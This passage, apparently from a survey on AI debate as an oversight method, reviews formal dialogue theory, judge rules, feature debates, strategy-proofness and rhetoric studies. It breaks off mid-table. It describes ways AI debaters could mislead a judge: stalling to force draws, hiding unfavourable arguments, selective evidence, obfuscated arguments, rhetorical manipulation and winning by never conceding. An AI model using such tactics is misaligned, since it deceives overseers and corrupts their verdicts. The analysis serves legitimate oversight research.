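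In *Some preliminary steps towards a meta-theory for formal inter-agent dialogues*, Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge used the same reasoning to limit how deeply challenges can nest. A listener can challenge a claim and then each of its premises, but no deeper, because a premise's only support is itself. In the information-seeking protocol, a successful dialogue about a claim with n premises takes at most 3n + 6 moves, or 36 for ten premises.

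These short dialogues can end before the agents have shared everything relevant that they know. In an example from the 2002 paper, one agent in an inquiry knows two rules, "if q, then p" and "if r, then p", and the other knows r. Together they can prove p, but if the first agent opens with the rule about q, the other has nothing to add and the inquiry ends without a proof. Allowing the agents to go back and try the second rule would fix this but make the dialogue longer. Black and Hunter's exhaustive strategy, described earlier, avoids the problem by making agents pursue every relevant rule.

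The ban on repetition can also block a good argument. Prakken gives an example for a related persuasion protocol. Wilma believes q and "if q, then p", while Bob has a weaker belief that p is false. Wilma claims p, Bob claims not-p, she asks why, and he answers with not-p itself. She may not repeat her claim or her question, so the dialogue ends in disagreement before she can mention q, even though their combined beliefs support p.

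Mackenzie's ban on circular support has a narrower purpose, and Wilma can still answer every challenge with something new. Prakken points out that it also misses circles in which a speaker defends a proposition and, when that defence is attacked, uses the proposition as a premise in the counterattack. The ban also fails when speakers may give several alternative replies. It is unclear whether a protocol should exclude every circular argument. In the protocols of Parsons and colleagues, an agent that supports a premise with itself signals that it has no deeper grounds to give.

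A dialogue that is guaranteed to terminate may still be slow. Parsons and colleagues show that, in ordinary propositional logic, deciding whether a set of beliefs contains an argument for a given conclusion is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. Complexity theorists generally believe that the hardest problems in this class are harder than any in NP. An agent could therefore stall before its first move while it works out whether it has an argument to offer.

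Language models do not have an explicit, fixed stock of premises, and they can nearly always write another reason or objection. Prakken makes a similar point about people, who can learn from each other, consult a database or make new observations during a dialogue. He concludes that realistic dialogues often end because of an outside decision, and that formal termination results have limited practical value. He also warns that self-interested software agents will search every legal move to avoid losing. Among people, a convention such as "do not challenge too much" may be enough, but designers may have to make it an explicit rule for software.

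### The relevance rule

Prakken's relevance rule keeps a dialogue on its topic. It uses his running score, in which an attack puts its target *out* as long as the attack is *in*. The proponent is winning while the opening move is in. An attack is relevant if it changes who is winning, and a concession or retraction is relevant if an attack on the same target would have been relevant. Only relevant moves are legal, and the turn passes as soon as the speaker is winning. Each turn therefore consists of any number of concessions and retractions, followed by at most one attack.

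Suppose Paul and Olga have another argument about his car. The table shows the status of each move after P5, when Paul is winning, and after each of two replies Olga might make.

| Move | Replies to | After P5 | If Olga attacks P3 | If Olga attacks P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: the car is safe | – | in | in | out |
| O2: why? | P1 | out | out | in |
| P3: it has an airbag | O2 | out | out | out |
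| O4: the airbag is disconnected, since a warning light is on | P3 | in | in | in |
| P5: it did well in a crash test | O2 | in | in | out |

Olga cannot legally add that the airbag protects only the driver, because O4 has already defeated P3 and a second attack on it would leave Paul winning. She can instead object that the crash test used a newer model. This defeats P5 and leaves her original question unanswered, so she is then winning.

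An illegal move can become legal later. If Paul shows that the warning light is faulty, he defeats O4 and P3 is in again. Olga may then raise her point about the driver.

Under this rule, Olga can't give two independent arguments in one turn, because the first one already puts her ahead. This suits a quick exchange but not a parliamentary debate, where speakers have to answer a whole speech at once. Prakken therefore defines a weaker version, under which an attack is legal if it gives the speaker a new way of winning or removes one of the opponent's. Olga could then raise the newspaper reports and the car's top speed together, and Paul would have to answer both.

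Both versions exclude useful but indirect lines of argument. For example, the prosecutor's question about whether the witness is a student does not change who is winning when he asks it. The rule also allows arguments that are irrelevant in the everyday sense, because it depends only on the structure of the replies. Prakken's example is "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round", which may count as relevant if it answers the right move.

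Requiring moves to be relevant does not end the chain of whys either. Each of Bob's challenges puts Wilma behind and each of her answers puts her ahead again, so every move is relevant. Prakken mentions two remedies. The designer can specify background knowledge that nobody may challenge, or a third party can reverse the burden of proof after a challenge, so that Bob has to argue against Wilma's premise instead of asking for more support. In an AI debate, the judge could take that role.

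### When agreement reflects what both sides know

If two agents agree, an overseer would want to know whether their combined beliefs support the conclusion. Prakken reports that, for one persuasion protocol, Parsons and McBurney proved that if both parties are committed to the claim at the end, it follows from their joint beliefs once all the counterarguments in those beliefs are taken into account.

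The guarantee does not extend to the three simple protocols described above. *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) shows that it can fail even when each agent asserts or accepts only claims for which it has an argument that survives every attack it can construct from its own beliefs and the other agent's commitments.

Their counterexample, which uses abstract letters, can be retold about a car. Paul's agent believes that the car has an airbag, that an airbag makes it safe, and that nobody has inspected the brakes. Olga's agent believes that a car with uninspected brakes is not safe. The two beliefs about the brakes are stronger than the two about the airbag, so the combined beliefs count against the claim that the car is safe. But Paul's agent does not know that the inspection matters, and Olga's does not know that it never took place. Paul's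 agent therefore says that the car is safe and Olga's agent accepts this, without either saying anything it disbelieves.

The order in which agents present arguments can also affect the outcome. In another example from the 2003 paper, the first agent has two arguments for a conclusion, one that relies on b and one that relies on f. The second agent believes b, and believes that b and f cannot both be true. If the first agent starts with the argument from b, the second accepts the conclusion. If it starts with the argument from f, the second agent can then attack both arguments, and the argument from b no longer succeeds.

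Parsons and colleagues argue that the order stops mattering exactly when the agents accept all and only the claims that their combined beliefs support. To do this, the agents must state every belief that bears on the claim, and those beliefs are hard to identify in advance. The only method the researchers could offer was an inquiry protocol without turn-taking, in which agents answer a challenge with every argument they have and state every rule that might form the next step. A weak judge may not be able to read that much.

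They also note that some designers might want tactics to affect the outcome, for instance to build agents with rhetorical skill. Others will want the result to depend on what the participants know and not on how cleverly they play, as in a well-designed auction. An overseer has good reason to prefer the second kind of dialogue.

Freer protocols avoid some of these failures, but if they let one agent answer a premise with a counterclaim and the other answer that in turn, counterclaims can nest without a fixed limit. Parsons and colleagues show that the argument can then continue as long as either side has something new to say. They also show that the agents may lose an agreement they have already reached, or even swap positions.

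Suppose Paul persuades Olga that his car is safe. Later, while talking about something else, she mentions which garage fitted his tyres. Paul knows that this garage sold faulty tyres, so he now thinks the car is unsafe. Olga doesn't know this and still believes the car is safe. The disagreement-resolution protocol of Jiang and colleagues stops when the parties agree, so an overseer using it here would record a consensus that Olga's remark about the garage would have undone.

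### Betz's simulations of consensus and truth

A conclusion can be false even if it follows from everything both parties believe. In his book *Debate Dynamics* (2013), the philosopher Gregor Betz used computer simulations to study when argument leads to consensus and when it leads to truth. Each simulated arguer marks every sentence in a pool as true or false, and these marks make up its position. The program introduces deductively valid arguments one at a time. A position is coherent if it doesn't accept all the premises of any of these arguments while rejecting the conclusion. If a new argument makes an arguer's position incoherent, the arguer moves to the nearest coherent one.

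Betz measures how far the arguments constrain the arguers by their inferential density. For n sentences and σ remaining coherent positions,

D = (n − log₂ σ) / n.

The density is 0 when every combination of answers is coherent and 1 when only one is left. In the simulations, arguers on average moved closer to each other and to the truth as density increased, but they came reliably close only at high densities.

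A made-up example with three true sentences, a, b and c, helps explain the pattern. The table adds one argument at a time. The last two columns show how often two arguers with randomly chosen coherent positions would agree on a sentence, and how often one such arguer would be right about it.

| Argument added | Coherent positions left | Density | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
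| a, therefore b | 6 | 0.14 | 54% | 50% |
| b, therefore c | 4 | 0.33 | 58% | 50% |
| not-a, therefore b | 2 | 0.67 | 83% | 83% |
| c, therefore a | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

In this example, the first two arguments increase agreement but not accuracy. After the second, an arguer can still coherently reject all three true sentences. If two arguers both do this, they agree completely and have no reason to move, so early consensus is weak evidence of truth. Later arguments rule out rejecting all three.

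The link between density and truth depends on the arguments being valid. A valid argument can never rule out the position that is right about everything, so as other positions are eliminated, the arguers have to approach the truth. If everyone accepted an invalid argument, it could eliminate that position, and further argument would then lead the arguers to agree on a falsehood. Obfuscated arguments create this danger in AI debate.

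### Do language models converge on the truth or on each other?

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read each other's answers and reasoning, and answer again. After a few rounds, the majority answer usually becomes the group's answer. Unlike AI debate used for oversight, this method has no judge to decide between the models and doesn't require any of them to defend an assigned side.

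In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effects of discussion and voting. On seven benchmarks, a majority vote on the models' independent answers accounted for most of the gains that researchers had credited to multi-agent debate. Choi and colleagues explained this with a model in which the agents' beliefs form a martingale, a random process whose expected next value always equals its present value. In this model, discussion can change an agent's belief in the right answer, but on average it does not strengthen or weaken that belief.

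Suppose, as a simplified case, that three of five models have the right answer, and in each round every model copies the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group. The expected share of right answers stays at 60 per cent, so when all five eventually agree, there is a 60 per cent chance that they agree on the right answer. A majority vote before the discussion would certainly have been right. If only two models had started with the right answer and the other three had shared a wrong one, the vote would have been wrong, and copying would have led to the right answer 40 per cent of the time.

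The result depends on right and wrong answers being equally persuasive. If models can tell a good argument from a bad one, the share of right answers should tend to rise. Choi and colleagues found that debate helped when they changed the procedure to favour corrections. But in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that discussion sometimes lowered accuracy, even in groups where stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Models often gave up correct answers after reading another model's faulty reasoning.

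The 2026 experiment by Jiang and colleagues allows a rough check on the martingale model. Because one of the two experts always started with the right answer, random copying would have produced correct agreements half the time. The published figures imply that 62 to 65 per cent of agreements were correct, which is better than random copying but no better than always following the stronger expert. The improvement over copying may have come simply from the weaker expert deferring more often, and the experiment gives little sign that exchanging arguments added anything beyond that.

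### Delay and round limits

A participant who expects to lose an argument has a reason to keep it from ending. Prakken notes that a player may keep talking until the other side is tired enough to stop. Models do not tire, but a longer debate costs more to compute and gives the judge more to read.

Whether delay helps a debater depends on how the rules treat an unfinished debate. If a debater has a 20 per cent chance of winning on the merits and a draw is worth half a win, forcing a draw more than doubles its expected reward. Even without draws, delay can help the side that does not bear the burden of persuasion, because that side only has to avoid losing. The listener in the persuasion protocol of Parsons and colleagues is in this position.

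A fixed limit on the number of rounds guarantees that a dialogue ends, but not that it settles the dispute. Walton and Krabbe's system ends after a set number of turns, and nobody wins unless one side has conceded or retracted by then. Combining a fixed limit with Prakken's running score would produce a winner, but often just for attacking last, because under the relevance rule every attack changes who is winning. Olga could save a bare "why?" for the final turn and win because Paul had no turn left to answer. To prevent this, a designer could ignore any challenge that the other side had no chance to answer.

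A limit can also end a debate before the honest debater reaches the error. If the prime-counting debate over 2¹⁰⁰ numbers stopped after 60 of its 100 splits, the disputed block would still contain 2⁴⁰ numbers, about a trillion, and the judge could not check Alice's count. Her false answer would survive even if she did not delay. The designer has to base the limit on the size of the dispute as well as the judge's patience.

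The full prime-counting debate cannot stall, because the designer can calculate the number of rounds in advance. The 2020 rules of Barnes and colleagues also narrow the debate in each round, but a verbal objection has no size that must shrink by half. A debater can answer it with an argument just as long and hard to settle, so debates under these rules still needed a round limit.

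## When honest argument is the best strategy

A debater that stalls to force a draw may be obeying every rule, because a protocol does not specify which legal moves are advantageous. Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, define a strategy as a complete plan that specifies what a participant does at every decision, whatever arguments it holds and whatever it has learned by then. Examples are "reveal everything I know" and "wait for the other side's case, then reveal only what answers it".

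When each side has private knowledge, a winning strategy has to work against every argument the opponent might hold, and a debater often cannot tell whether it has such a strategy. A dominant strategy is less demanding. It only has to be the best choice whatever the others do, and it can still lose. In economics, mechanism design is the problem of choosing rules under which self-interested players produce a good outcome. An overseer would like honest argument to be a dominant strategy, as it is for Alice in the sensitivity protocol.

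### A judge with time for two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, study a judge who needs to know five facts but has time to hear only two. One of their examples compares two television channels. For each of the five weekdays, an expert has written a report on which channel is better that day. Alice argues for channel A and Bob for channel B, and the right answer is the channel that is better on most days. Both debaters have read all the reports, but the judge has read none. Each debater can quote only reports that favour its own side, and cannot misquote them.

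Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rule that leads to the wrong verdict in the fewest of the 32 possible patterns of reports, assuming both debaters play as well as they can under that rule. If the verdict depends on chance, they count the probability that it is wrong.

| Format | Best rule | Mistakes in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone quotes two reports | Alice wins if both come from Monday to Wednesday, or both from Thursday and Friday | 4 |
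| Both quote one report at the same time | Bob wins if his day is next to Alice's, counting Friday as next to Monday | 5 |
| Alice quotes one report, then Bob quotes one | The reply rule below | 3 |

If any two reports were enough for Alice to win, she would win wrongly in all ten patterns where exactly two days favour her. The better rule requires two reports from the same group. Any three days split between two groups include at least two from the same group, so Alice still wins whenever she should, and she wins wrongly in only four patterns.

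The simultaneous format does worst because the debaters have to guess each other's moves. If only Monday and Tuesday favour Alice, she should lose. But Bob has to answer Monday with Friday and Tuesday with Wednesday, and he doesn't know which day she will quote, so he loses half the time.

### Why the same reply can be strong or weak

The best rule for the sequential format lists the replies that win for Bob.

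| Alice quotes | Bob wins only if he quotes |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose Alice quotes Monday and Bob replies with Wednesday. Each side has shown one day, but Alice wins because Bob would have quoted Tuesday if it had favoured him. Tuesday must therefore favour Alice, which gives her two days to his one. Bob has the majority only if Thursday and Friday both favour him, so if the remaining patterns are equally likely, Alice is right with probability 3/4.

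If Bob had replied with Tuesday, the judge would have learned something about Alice as well, because she opens with an unanswerable report if she has one. She would have opened with Wednesday if both Wednesday and Thursday supported her, and with Friday if Monday, Thursday and Friday did. Ruling out these cases leaves five possible patterns for the last three days. Alice has the majority in only one, so she is right with probability 1/5.

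The rule also has a property that looks like a fallacy. Neither Monday's report nor Wednesday's counts as an answer to the other, so whichever is quoted first wins. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model has such a pair of reports. The strength of a reply depends partly on which better replies the debater chose not to give.

People seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether Wednesday's or Thursday's report was the better reply to Tuesday's, and about 69 per cent chose Wednesday's. Another question was about a debate over whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals, in which the opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok. Half of 38 students chose Manila as the best counterexample, and at most 21 per cent chose each of Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. The samples are small, and Glazer and Rubinstein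 say their intuition needs more experimental support.

A rule that people can state in ordinary language may lose the advantage of debate. Suppose cities are divided into two groups, those in the Far East and those elsewhere. If a reply wins only when it comes from the same group as the argument it answers, the rule produces seven mistakes. Requiring a single speaker to give two examples from the same group produces only four. A designer who adds an opponent but judges replies by a crude rule could therefore do worse than with no opponent.

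### Claims that the opponent can challenge

All these mistakes arise because speakers may only make statements they can prove on the spot. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that a different format eliminates them. Alice names three days that she says favour her, and Bob wins if he can quote a report showing that one of them favours him. If Alice has a majority, she names three days that do favour her, and Bob has no such report to quote. If she doesn't, at least one of her three days favours Bob, and he quotes the report for that day. The judge always reaches the right verdict after reading at most one report.

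This format is close to what AI debate is meant to do, since Alice makes a broad claim and Bob directs the judge to its weakest part. It depends much more on Bob than the other formats do, because the judge never checks Alice's claims independently.

Allowing admissions also removes the mistakes. In another format, Alice may either quote a report in her favour or concede a day to Bob, and her choice determines which replies would defeat her. If she concedes Friday, Bob must show that Monday, Tuesday or Thursday favours him, which he can't do if all three favour her. The admission helps Alice prove her case because the judge can infer from it where her other evidence lies.

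### Feature debates

Kovařík and Carey analyse a broader model in which the debaters also choose their answers. They describe the world by a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question is about some function f of these features, such as the probability that a claim is true. A feature debate has four stages:

1. Both debaters see the whole world and simultaneously give answers, a₁ and a₂.
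2. They take turns revealing one feature each, for N rounds. A random draw decides who starts.
3. The judge starts from the correct probabilities for all possible worlds, updates on the 2N revealed features and arrives at an estimate f̂.
4. The first debater receives |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and the second receives the negative of this amount.

In this model, the debaters never lie about a feature, because the judge can check any single feature and punish a lie that the opponent points out. They can still mislead by choosing what to reveal.

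Suppose a software update is safe if it has passed its tests and the operator can undo it. The judge considers each condition equally likely to be true or false, so the judge's initial estimate of the probability that the update is safe is 1/4. In fact both conditions hold, so the true answer is 1. In a one-round debate, Alice can reveal that the update passed its tests, which raises the estimate to 1/2. Bob reveals something irrelevant, and the debate ends. If Alice answered 1 and Bob answered 1/2, she receives −1/2. With two rounds, she can reveal that both conditions hold, which raises the estimate to 1, and she receives +1/2.

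Kovařík and Carey prove that truthful answers win if the question depends on no more features than each debater can reveal, because either debater can then prove the whole answer alone. One more feature can break the guarantee. For some questions, the worst-case error is then as large as possible, and for others the average error is 1/2. In the software example, with 20 conditions, all true, and only ten rounds, the judge would end with an estimate of 1/1,024.

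This failure depends on how the judge interprets what a debater leaves out. Kovařík and Carey's judge treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them. A judge like Glazer and Rubinstein's would notice that Bob revealed something irrelevant when he could have won by showing a single false condition. If Bob knows all the conditions and wants to win, but doesn't name a false one, they must all be true. One round would then be enough, however many conditions there were.

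### When selected evidence misleads

Kovařík and Carey construct three kinds of question to make debate fail. In one kind, the answer depends on whether several conditions all hold. This is unfair to the honest side, which has to prove every condition while the other side only has to avoid helping.

In the second kind, the debate is unstable. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of ten switches are on. All ten are on, but the judge thinks each has only a 1 per cent chance of being on. The judge initially puts the probability of an odd number at about 9 per cent. Revealing that one switch is on raises this to 92 per cent, revealing a second lowers it to 7 per cent, and revealing a third raises it to 93 per cent. The judge is confident after each reveal, and in a short debate the last speaker wins.

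The third kind involves distractions. The update might have a rare fault that would make it unsafe, along with an equally rare patch that fixes the fault. If Bob reveals the fault, the judge's estimate falls sharply and stays low until Alice uses a turn to reveal the patch. Several such pairs can use up all her turns, and she needs even more turns for a fault that takes several facts to explain away.

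Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the debaters' rewards change much when they speak in the opposite order. A large change is a sign that the debate isn't tracking the truth. This check would expose the problem with the switches, but it would miss the failure in the one-round software debate, where the estimate ends at 1/2 whichever debater speaks first.

Debates work better when each fact is independent evidence for or against a claim. Each fact then multiplies the odds of the claim by a fixed factor, and each debater's best strategy is to reveal its strongest evidence. But the outcome can still be wrong if one side has a few strong points and the other has many weak ones. Suppose the odds start even, six facts each double them, and two facts each divide them by four. With all the evidence, the odds are 64 to 16, so the claim has an 80 per cent probability of being true.

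| Rounds | Final odds | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 4 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 to 16 | 20% |
| 3 | 8 to 16 | 33% |
| 4 | 16 to 16 | 50% |
| 5 | 32 to 16 | 67% |
| 6 | 64 to 16 | 80% |

In such debates, each debater's best answer is the judge's final estimate. So in a two-round debate, both debaters do best to answer 20 per cent, even though they know the correct figure is 80 per cent. The result is also worse with two rounds than with one.

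If the debaters reveal their strongest evidence first, the judge can at least see that the verdict could still be reversed. If the judge knows that there are eight relevant facts, then after two rounds they know that four remain. Each unseen fact in favour can at most double the odds, so together they could raise the odds from 1:4 to 4:1. The judge shouldn't treat the question as settled until the remaining evidence is too weak to reverse the result.

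Kovařík and Carey also prove a bound for debates in which each move reveals only one binary digit of a feature. If each feature matters at most half as much as the one before, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^k, where k is √N rounded down and L limits how much f can vary overall. With L = 1, the error is at most 1/8 after nine rounds and 1/32 after 25. The bound requires someone to know in advance how quickly the features lose importance.

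### When hiding an argument pays

Rahwan and Larson ask whether an argument graph can give its participants a reason to be honest. In their mechanism, all participants reveal arguments at the same time, and a program accepts those in the grounded extension. Participants can hide arguments but cannot invent them, because an outside verifier would catch and exclude them.

Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, suppose that each participant cares about only one argument, its focal argument. They give an abstract example with four arguments in a chain. Applied to a dispute about Paul's car, it might look like this:

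| | Argument | Known to | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The technician's logbook is unreliable, since it contains wrong dates | Paul | 2 |
| 2 | The instruments were accurate, since the logbook records a recalibration | The technician | 3 |
| 3 | The crash test proves nothing, since the instruments were inaccurate | Olga | 4 |
| 4 | The car is safe, since it passed the crash test | Paul | none |

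Paul wants the program to accept argument 4. If everyone reveals everything, it accepts argument 1, which defeats 2. Argument 3 then stands and defeats 4, so Paul loses. If he keeps quiet about the wrong dates, the technician's argument (2) defeats Olga's (3) and Paul wins. Everything he says is true, but he has let the program rely on a logbook he knows to be unreliable.

Rahwan and colleagues prove that revealing everything is a dominant strategy for every participant if none of them holds an argument that attacks their own focal argument, either directly or through a chain with an odd number of attacks. In the example, argument 1 reaches argument 4 in three attacks, so the condition fails. The proof relies on the fact that adding an argument can't remove another from the grounded extension unless such an odd chain leads from the new argument to the accepted one. If Paul has no arguments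 that attack his focal argument in this way, revealing more can't hurt him.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose Paul also has a certificate proving that the instruments were accurate on the day of the test. The certificate defeats argument 3 whether or not the logbook is accepted, so he gains nothing by hiding the wrong dates.

Rahwan and Larson (2008) considered participants who want as many of their own arguments accepted as possible. They proved that honesty is a dominant strategy if no participant has arguments that attack each other, either directly or through a chain with an odd number of attacks. They also stated the converse, but their proof covers only one graph. Some of these chains seem harmless, judging by the case with the certificate.

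In AI debate, the most obvious reason for a debater to hide a fact is that it counts against the debater's own answer. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply in this case, because the fact gives the debater an argument that directly attacks its own focal argument.

If participants can also lie, the theorem needs the additional condition that no argument a participant lacks defends that participant's focal argument, directly or through a chain. In other words, no lie can be useful. That seems unrealistic for a debate in ordinary language, where a debater can nearly always think of a false statement that would help its case.

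### Finding a winning move

Even a debater who is free to choose what to reveal may find it hard to choose well. *Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, 2021) illustrates the danger of saying too much with a murder case from earlier research. The prosecutor says that the police found the defendant's identity card near the scene. The defendant replies that somebody had stolen it. Later he says that he was at a certain facility at the time of the murder. The prosecutor then points out that nobody can enter that facility without an identity card, so the defendant's alibi contradicts his claim that the card had been stolen.

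A player can lose by saying too little as well as by saying too much. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) gives small examples of both. In one, a player has two arguments for a claim, but the opponent can use a step in the second argument against the claim. The player wins by giving only the first. In another, the opponent has an argument against the claim that depends on a premise the player can dispute. The player wins only by giving both the argument for the claim and the argument against that premise.

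In their game, the two sides share some facts and rules, and each also has private rules. On its turn, a player reveals any subset of its private rules, and the move succeeds if the public rules then justify the player's claim. If both sides knew all the rules from the start, the game would take one move, since either could calculate the outcome. With private rules, deciding whether a successful move exists is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would also provide an efficient method for every other problem in NP.

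The problem is in NP because a proposed move is easy to check. Add the chosen rules to the public ones and work out what follows, which takes polynomial time. To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, the 2021 paper starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three statements such as "x is true" or "y is false". The question is whether some choice of truth values makes at least one statement in every clause correct. The proof turns the formula into a debate:

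1. For each variable x, the player has two private rules. One asserts x and the other asserts not-x.
2. For each statement in a clause, a public rule says that if the statement holds, the clause is satisfied.
3. Another public rule says that if all the clauses are satisfied, the player's claim holds.

If the player reveals both x and not-x, the logic accepts neither, because they conflict and neither is stronger. The player must therefore choose one value for each variable it needs. Its claim succeeds exactly when those choices satisfy every clause, so a successful move is a solution to the formula.

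With the clauses (x or y or z), (not-x or not-y or z) and (x or not-y or not-z), revealing x and not-y satisfies all three. Revealing x and y leaves the second clause unsatisfied, and revealing all six private rules establishes nothing, because every statement is then contested. With 50 variables, there are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) ways to choose the values.

The paper extends the result to structured arguments evaluated using the grounded extension. Unless P equals NP, no method can efficiently find a successful move in every such debate. A debater defending a true claim may therefore fail to find the combination of arguments that would show it is true.

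The theorem is less informative about typical debates, because it covers the hardest possible collections of rules, and real arguments may be much easier to search. Programs that solve satisfiability problems routinely handle industrial cases with many thousands of variables, and a debater with ten private arguments has only 1,024 subsets to consider. The result also gives neither side an advantage, since a dishonest debater faces the same search. It doesn't make the judge's task hard either, because the outcome of a given move is easy to compute.

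The theorem covers only a single move. A move that succeeds now may give the opponent what it needs for a reply, as the defendant's alibi did, so an efficient way to find successful moves would not be a winning strategy. Two copies of the same model with access to the same documents would have less private knowledge, so they would be closer to the version of the game in which both sides know all the rules, though they might still notice different things.

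### What honest debaters have to rely on

The positive results depend on evidence that someone can verify. Glazer and Rubinstein's debaters cannot misquote a report, Kovařík and Carey's judge can check a feature, and Rahwan and Larson rely on an outside verifier. In some AI debates, a program can verify evidence, for example by confirming that a quotation appears in a document. A step of reasoning or a report of what an experiment showed is much harder to verify, so the judge has to decide whether to believe the debater.

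The judge also has to apply the rule the debaters expect. Under the best sequential rule, the judge treats Wednesday as a losing reply to Monday even though the two reports carry equal weight. A judge who only counted reports would see a tie in every debate. Glazer and Rubinstein also consider a judge who can choose how to interpret the arguments instead of following an announced rule. The optimal rule can still emerge as an equilibrium, but so can a simpler convention that leads to seven mistakes. In that convention, Alice quotes the first day in her favour, Bob quotes his next one, and the judge assumes that any day they skipped favours the other side. Designers would therefore have to train or instruct the judge to use the better rule and make sure the debaters know it. This assumes the judge weighs evidence correctly, which real judges often fail to do.

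A judge can safely draw conclusions from an opponent's silence only if the opponent knows the counterargument. In the format where Alice names three days, suppose she always includes as many true days as she can, and Bob independently recognises each of her false claims 80 per cent of the time. The judge's expected number of mistakes rises from zero to about 2.2 in 32. If Bob recognises only half of the false claims, it rises to about 6.4. Once he misses more than about a third, the judge would do better to listen to Alice alone under the two-group rule, which results in four mistakes. Training both debaters from the same model makes their knowledge more equal, but it may also give them the same blind spots, so that Bob misses the errors Alice makes.

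## Rhetoric and the errors of judges

Even the best rule for weighing replies fails if the judge responds to how a debater presents the evidence rather than to what it supports. Rhetorical success is a change in the verdict that the content of the arguments does not warrant. If Paul starts calling his car's airbag a "supplemental inflatable restraint system" and the judge finds his case stronger, his gain is purely rhetorical because he has added no evidence.

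Clear writing also changes verdicts, and an overseer should want this effect. If Olga explains her point about the car's maximum speed in plainer words and the judge finally understands it, the verdict moves towards what her argument already supported. To tell clarity from rhetoric, a researcher can make the same kind of change to the right side's argument and, separately, to the wrong side's, then compare the effects. Clarity should help the right side more, because it also makes the flaws in a bad case easier to see, whereas a rhetorical device helps whichever side uses it.

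### Perceived and formal persuasiveness

Robinson and colleagues compared how persuasive debaters seemed with how often they won under a version of Prakken's persuasion system. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and nine language model set-ups. GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium each took part alone, as a team of specialised agents, and as a team that could also retrieve examples from a collection of political arguments. All 192 debates were about the trade-offs of government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. A debater lost by conceding the other side's opening claim or retracting its own. If neither side did so within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a student took part, the debate was a draw.

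The formal ranking comes from these wins, losses and draws. For the perceived ranking, 3,234 people read pairs of four-turn excerpts and chose the speaker with the more persuasive arguments, which produced 9,702 judgments. Both rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater i a strength θᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)).

The table shows some of the largest differences between the two rankings.

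| Debater | Perceived rank | Formal rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o team with retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3 team with retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 2 |
| Most persuasive student, according to readers | 10 | 20 |
| Student with the best formal record | 15 | 1 |
| Least persuasive student, according to readers | 22 | 10 |

The nine model set-ups took the first nine places in the perceived ranking, but a student came first in the formal ranking. Robinson and colleagues write that people took six of the top ten formal places, but their published ranking shows five.

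The full rankings show a weaker contrast between people and models than these examples suggest. When each student is paired with each model set-up, the model ranks higher in all 117 pairs for perceived persuasiveness and in 90 for formal success. Most of the disagreement between the two rankings is over the order of students among themselves and of model set-ups among themselves. Among the nine model set-ups, 22 of the 36 pairs change order, so a set-up's perceived persuasiveness did not predict its success under the formal rules.

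### Winning by refusing to concede

A debater in this study could do well in the formal ranking without having the better arguments. Each model decided for itself whether it had made a concession or retraction that lost the debate. As in any pure persuasion dialogue, a debater could avoid losing by never conceding or retracting, so the ranking partly measures stubbornness. The teams with retrieval may have ranked lower because they were more willing to admit good points, which an overseer would welcome. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that models may differ in their willingness to concede and that a neutral adjudicator might produce different results.

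The two rankings also rest on different material, since readers saw four turns and the formal result depended on the whole debate. The debates covered only one topic, which has no right answer, so the study can't show that rhetoric led anyone to a false conclusion. Many pairs of debaters never met, and the Mistral set-ups never debated a student. Robinson and colleagues ran no significance tests, and the models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current ones. The study does show that a debater's formal record can differ from its appeal to readers, though neither measures whether its claims are true.

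In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan (2025) also had people debate language models under a formal dialogue model. The models debated coherently and changed the beliefs of both their opponents and the audience. De Wynter and Yuan treated this skill as separate from understanding how the arguments fit together, which they tested on the same debates.

Better presentation does not always win debates. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model faced human experts in Oxford-style debates, and five people rated each debate without knowing who the speakers were. They generally scored the model higher than the experts for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for evidence, originality and convincingness. The model won 51.2 per cent of the time, so its better presentation seems to have helped it little against skilled opponents.

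### Four manipulations in detective debates

Testing whether rhetoric misleads judges requires questions with known answers. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used four detective stories. One language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each described the facts that favoured its side, made its accusation, and then replied to the other. The judges had not read the stories.

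Liu and colleagues wrote one ordinary debate for each of four stories, then rewrote one side's accusation and reply to exploit a known bias in human judgment. Four manipulations, two sides and two versions of each gave 16 rewritten debates per story, for a total of 68 debates including the ordinary ones. They had 400 people judge one debate each and excluded those who failed a comprehension check or read too fast, which left 369.

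The effect Δ compares how often side A won when it was the manipulated side with how often it won when side B was:

Δ = ½ × [P(A wins | A manipulates) − P(A wins | B manipulates)].

| Manipulation | Change to one side's argument | Shift towards that side, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
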